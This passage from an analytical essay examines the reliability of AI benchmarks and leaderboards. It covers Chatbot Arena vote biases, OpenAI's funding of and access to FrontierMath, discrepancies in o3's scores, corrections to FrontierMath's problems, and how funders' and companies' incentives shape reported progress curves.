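However, adjusting for style can remove real differences in quality, since one answer may be longer because it covers something the other leaves out. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and warned that a positive tone might go with better answers. Nobody assigned styles to answers at random, so the votes alone can't show how much of style's effect is bias. The right adjustment also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard, because style had different effects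 there.

Arena has used the same technique for other biases. In 2026 it began to count votes from battles it inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, so it added a term for each bias.

### What a vote rewards

A vote can reflect anything a person notices while reading two answers, such as clarity, a helpful tone, an obvious mistake or code that visibly fails. That covers much of what people want from a chatbot, including a lot that a fixed test with an answer key misses.

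Voters can't penalize errors they don't detect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people and AI judges to rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, and reported a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. A confident guess may also win more votes than "I don't know", which would reward guessing as accuracy scores do on factual tests. The Decoder reports one critic's complaint that small models with almost no real-world knowledge ranked near the top, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the strongest for everyday use, ranked much lower.

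The effect of choosing versions by votes depends on how strongly votes correlate with the quality in question. If that correlation is r across a company's versions, and there are enough votes to make luck negligible, the highest-rated of 27 versions will on average be 2.0 × r standard deviations better in that quality than the average version. If r is 0.5, the improvement is one standard deviation. If r is zero, selection has no effect on the quality, and if r is negative, selection makes the released model worse. The claim that leaderboards distort development therefore doesn't hold for every quality. It is most plausible for accuracy on questions that voters cannot check, and least plausible for readability.

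Votes also miss improvements on tasks that few visitors bring. Ratings have no fixed maximum, but a model can gain only on prompts where voters see a difference. Suppose that a new model wins every battle on a share d of prompts and splits the rest evenly. Its win rate is (1 + d) / 2, so its lead is:

lead = 400 × log₁₀((1 + d) / (1 − d))

In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. A model that won on all of these prompts and tied on everything else would lead the general leaderboard by only 19 points, so a very large gain in expert work could look like a plateau. The site also used to limit prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many long documents and large programs.

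Arena has tried to measure what votes leave out. Since June 2026, its Agent Arena has ranked agents partly by users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. One of these measures, Steerability, originally recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the measure in September 2026, saying that the newest models needed fewer corrections and the old score didn't reflect this advantage.

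### Whether the ranking survives

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks but defends their usefulness. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken, though fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a ranking can be reliable even when the scores behind it are not. The magazine gives ImageNet, a test of image recognition, as an example of a benchmark that moved the field. In 2012, a neural network beat the other methods on it and set off the boom in deep learning. The margin was so wide that an error of a few points in every method's accuracy would not have changed the result.

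Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Moderate changes to the pass mark hardly affected the ranking on EverydayBench, but a different minimum ratio changed the order of the ranking on SWE-fficiency.

Whether private testing changes the order of models on Chatbot Arena depends on the size of the gap between them and on whether their scores are inflated equally. Adding 20 points to every company's score leaves the order the same, but adding 40 points to only one company's score can reverse any true gap of less than 40 points. In Cohere's experiments, four models were within 17 points and nine within 38, so a 40-point advantage could move a model past many of its neighbours, though it could not make up a gap of 200 points.

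Even a reliable ranking does not show the shape of a progress curve, because five successive models rank in the same order whether each improved on the last by 10 points or by 100.

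## FrontierMath, fundraising and the results that get announced

Companies on Chatbot Arena choose which versions of a model to publish. Earlier in the process, research funders determine which tests exist and who can take them. American research on speech and translation is a well-documented early case. It lost most of its funding in the 1960s, and shared tests helped it win government money again in the 1980s.

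### DARPA's shared tests

In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, Liberman (2010) traces the collapse to John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. A letter he published in 1969 did even more damage to speech recognition. In it, he accused the field's researchers of attracting money with "glamour" and "deceit", and complained that nobody learned anything definite from the elaborate systems they built.

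In 1986, Charles Wayne started a speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The research groups all worked on the same task with the same training and test data, and an automatic metric, fixed in advance, scored their results. Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

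A single score let DARPA show progress to people who could not judge the research themselves. Suppose a system gets half of all words wrong, and each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining errors. One year's gain would hardly be noticeable in a demonstration, but after ten years the error rate would be 17%. Liberman says this "proof of gradual progress" justified stable funding for decades, even when no product based on the technology was very successful. He also argues that the progress was real, because the small improvements added up to systems that worked in many applications.

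Kenneth Church, who had helped win the field over to statistical methods, later complained in *Emerging trends* (2017) that papers reported better and better numbers with less and less insight, and that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard".

The main funder of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, also competed on it, whereas DARPA funded its tests without competing in them.

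### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its funding deal with OpenAI. Epoch approached several possible funders before making the deal, under which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

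The public learned of this in stages:

- In November 2024, Epoch announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so, which Epoch had requested but not yet received.
- On 20 December, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model and Epoch disclosed the funding, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts.
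- In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch then explained who owned the problems and who could see them.

The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. In the comments on the contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One reader urged Epoch to get that in writing. In *bruce's Shortform*, the forum user bruce pointed out that the problem set with withheld solutions did not exist yet, so Epoch could not have used it to check o3's score.

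The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI had "secretly paid" for the benchmark and got privileged access in return. Epoch's account confirms the payment, the access and the delay in disclosing them. It doesn't show that OpenAI paid to get a flattering score, and it describes the benchmark as Epoch's own idea.

### Whether access raised the scores

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, and both the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest. If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the models should do better on the problems it has than on those Epoch keeps back. The table adds two earlier models, from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

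| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions (%) | Solved where Epoch withholds them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs on each problem) | 11 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52 | 42 |

On Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems OpenAI had than on the ones withheld from it. That is evidence against memorised solutions, but it is weak if the withheld problems are easier. Results from a rival's models on both groups would help. If a rival also solved about half of the withheld problems but almost none of the ones OpenAI had, OpenAI's scores of 18% or 25% on the latter would look suspicious.

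On Tiers 1–3 the difference is in the opposite direction, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions, the comparison is imprecise, and a gap of 10 points is compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from zero to about 25 points.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, was disappointed that the title meant there would probably be no new model to try. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25%. He described the o3 figure as an internal result "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

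OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%, while the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported. Several things had changed since December:

- **The model.** OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general, as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.
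- **The compute.** ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that the released model could not use as much computation per question as the preview. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, the preview had scored 76% and 88% at its two settings. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.
- **The problems.** OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also mentions that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness.

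The added problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and the preview had failed every added problem, the preview would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The remaining gap of about five points must come from the model, the compute, the harness or chance.

BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch's later figure. The higher score became the headline. A curve that uses the headline score rises from 2% to 25% in December, then falls to 10% for a model of the same name. A curve based on Epoch's tests of released models rises later and by less.

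In April, ARC Prize could have published an impressive score for o3. At its highest reasoning setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is 30%. ARC Prize noticed that the tasks a model finished first were usually the easier ones, so it left the result off its leaderboard and warned readers not to rely on it.

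### Tier 4 from 6% to 98%

In July 2025, o4-mini had the best score on Tier 4, solving three of 48 problems (6.3%), according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

| Model | Tier 4 score (%) | Private problems |
|---|---|---|
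| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3 | 48, original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | 48, original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 48, original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31 | 48, original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | 48, original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88 | 41, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6 | 41, corrected |

The largest step in the table comes where the problems changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so it found errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

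An error in a problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Several models correctly solved one public problem as written, but a wording mistake had made it a different question from the one its author intended. If every correct answer to the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. The actual maximum may have been higher, because some errors might have affected only some answers.

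The correction could explain much of the rise from 38% to 88%. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original problems. If it had missed all 12 of the problems that Epoch later corrected, and only because of faulty wording or answer keys, it would have scored 30 out of 41 on the new set, or 73%. In that extreme case, 35 of the 50 percentage points would come from the correction.

It explains much less of the rise over the whole period. Even if o4-mini had unfairly lost credit for the same 12 problems, its corrected score would be only 15 out of 41, or 37%, which leaves a gain of 61 points. Some of that gain may come from changes in the test conditions. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they were running out more often. It also ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical problems with its usual setup.

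Epoch has since retested a selection of notable models on the corrected problems. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch found that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. As with the two versions of SWE-bench, a progress curve should not join the old scores to the new ones.

Even on a fixed set of problems, researchers can reasonably plot either the score of the best single run or the share of problems that at least one model has solved at least once. In October 2025, those figures for FrontierMath were 29% and 57%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) recommends the lower figure for people who want to use a model and the higher one for people looking ahead. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach at the time may only have been faulty.

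Readers who cannot see the problems also have difficulty telling why a score rose. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that a jump from 30% to 60% could mean that a model reasons much better, or that many of the remaining problems were easier than their authors thought.

LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in an Epoch test on 29 September 2026, so scores on that benchmark can't rise any further. Scores are low again on Epoch's next benchmark, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which models must prove or disprove 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Astra scored 3% on it with a budget of $300 per problem, though it scored 97.6% on another test with FrontierMath in its name.

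### A launch page that kept changing

OpenAI's announcement of Astra mentions the Tier 4 result in its opening paragraph, along with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several figures changed after publication. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed the same, but the scores for the models listed beside it changed. The table converts each percentage into a number of problems out of 41.

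| Version of the page | Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 97.6% (40) | 87.8% (36) | 83% (34) | 4 problems |
| 3 September, about 5:17 p.m. | 97.6% (40) | 78% (32) | 80.5% (33) | 8 problems |
| 4 September | 97.6% (40) | 83% (34) | 83% (34) | 6 problems |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 doubled during the afternoon and then shrank again. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so a few different answers can change the lead considerably. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few points between runs and that the changes reflected its best estimate of how the available models perform.

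Some of the other changes helped Astra. Its hallucination rate on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then later went back to 4.2%. Other changes did not help Astra, such as when OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical test. OpenAI also doubled Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. Because the changes were mixed, it is hard to infer a motive from them alone. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late adjustments are common and suggested that companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

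OpenAI's note that its scores are "the maximum at any effort" matters more for a progress curve. Each point is the best score across several effort settings, so a model tested at more settings has more chances at a high score, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena.

Astra's advance looked smaller on a general index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on both of its main indices, and six points ahead of Sol on its Intelligence Index. These figures and OpenAI's can both be accurate, because OpenAI's headline used three tests on which Astra scored at or near the maximum.

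### One comparable result in three

A laboratory can also change the apparent trend by changing which tests it reports. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) that seven laboratories published for their flagship models between 2024 and 2026. They counted an agent result as comparable if the laboratory's previous flagship had a score on the same version of the benchmark, with the same subset of tasks and harness. Only a third of a card's agent results met that standard, so readers cannot use the rest to draw a trend line from the previous model.

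The count doesn't show that laboratories hide bad results, because they also drop tests when models score near the maximum, have seen the answers or have exposed faults in the marking, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues say that turnover has many causes and use the count only to motivate their research. Someone could check for selective reporting by running new models on the tests that their developers dropped. If developers were hiding weak results, the new models should have improved less on those tests than on the ones the developers kept.

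### What the money bought

The claim that funding determines which curves people see could mean that funders decide which tests exist, that companies decide which results to publicise, or that payment changes the results. The evidence differs for each.

Funders affect which tests exist. DARPA made shared tests a condition of its programme. Epoch says that a benchmark like FrontierMath needs substantial resources, and OpenAI paid for the main set and then commissioned harder problems. If no one funds a test of an ability, researchers may have no progress curve for it.

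Companies also choose which results to publicise, as OpenAI did with o3 and Astra. Evidence of deliberate distortion is rarer. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores, but Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

The evidence that payment changes an outside tester's results is much weaker. In three documented cases, a company paid for a test or provided computing credits, and the tester still published a poor result.

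| Company | Tester | What the company provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Epoch AI | Funding for FrontierMath | About 10% for o3, after OpenAI had announced over 25% |
| xAI | Epoch AI | A fee and credits to test Grok 4 | 2% on Tier 4 |
| OpenAI | ARC Prize | Credits to test o3 and o4-mini | Below 3% for both on ARC-AGI-2 |

Epoch AI says that it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and that it publishes every result. Grok 4's score may be too low, because errors in the connection to xAI's servers affected eight of the 48 problems. Three cases cannot rule out subtler influence, such as a tester's reluctance to offend a company that gives it early access. OpenAI's contract left Epoch free to publish scores but affected when the public learned about the funding.

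Forlini writes that leading a benchmark can win a company customers and sometimes help it hire researchers, and that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Those are good reasons for a company to care about its scores, but they don't show how much a high score matters to investors. That is hard to measure because a launch brings several pieces of news at once. Astra launched with new capabilities and prices 2.5 times as high as Sol's, so an investor who valued OpenAI more highly afterwards could have been responding to those rather than to its benchmark scores.

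### Who gains from which story

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". Nvidia sells those chips, so it gains if people believe him. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* suggests that Huang makes such declarations when his company needs the market to believe them. Its writer, who is building an AI product of his own, is inferring that motive. The stronger objection to Huang's claim is that there is no agreed test for AGI, and it holds regardless of Nvidia's financial interest.

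The same article shows that errors can also favour a sceptical story. It describes Astra's 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 as essentially tied with its predecessor, although that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. It then concludes that much reported progress comes from the harness. Romer was also premature in calling the funding dispute the "collapse" of FrontierMath, since Epoch used the benchmark for another year and a half and published results that embarrassed its sponsor.

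ARC Prize has an interest in both high and low scores. On OpenAI's livestream, it announced o3's record and a partnership on future benchmarks. Four months later it published o3's poor results with the statement that "AGI remains unsolved", and ended by inviting readers to fund more benchmarks. A score near zero helps show that such a benchmark is still needed.

Laboratories gain when a competitor's scores look unreliable. Cohere's researchers had this incentive when they audited Chatbot Arena, but Arena could check their experiments against its own records.

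Organisations that work on AI risk may find it easier to raise money when progress looks fast. Epoch's main funder at the time of the FrontierMath dispute was the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Open Philanthropy also supported work on AI risk, so both it and OpenAI could benefit from a steep curve, though for opposite reasons. Having both as funders would not necessarily cancel out a bias. METR, which studies dangerous capabilities, could also gain from alarm. Its new tasks in early 2026 made recent progress look faster, but its later correction shortened recent models' time horizons. METR published the methods behind both changes, so critics can examine them without guessing what it wanted to find.
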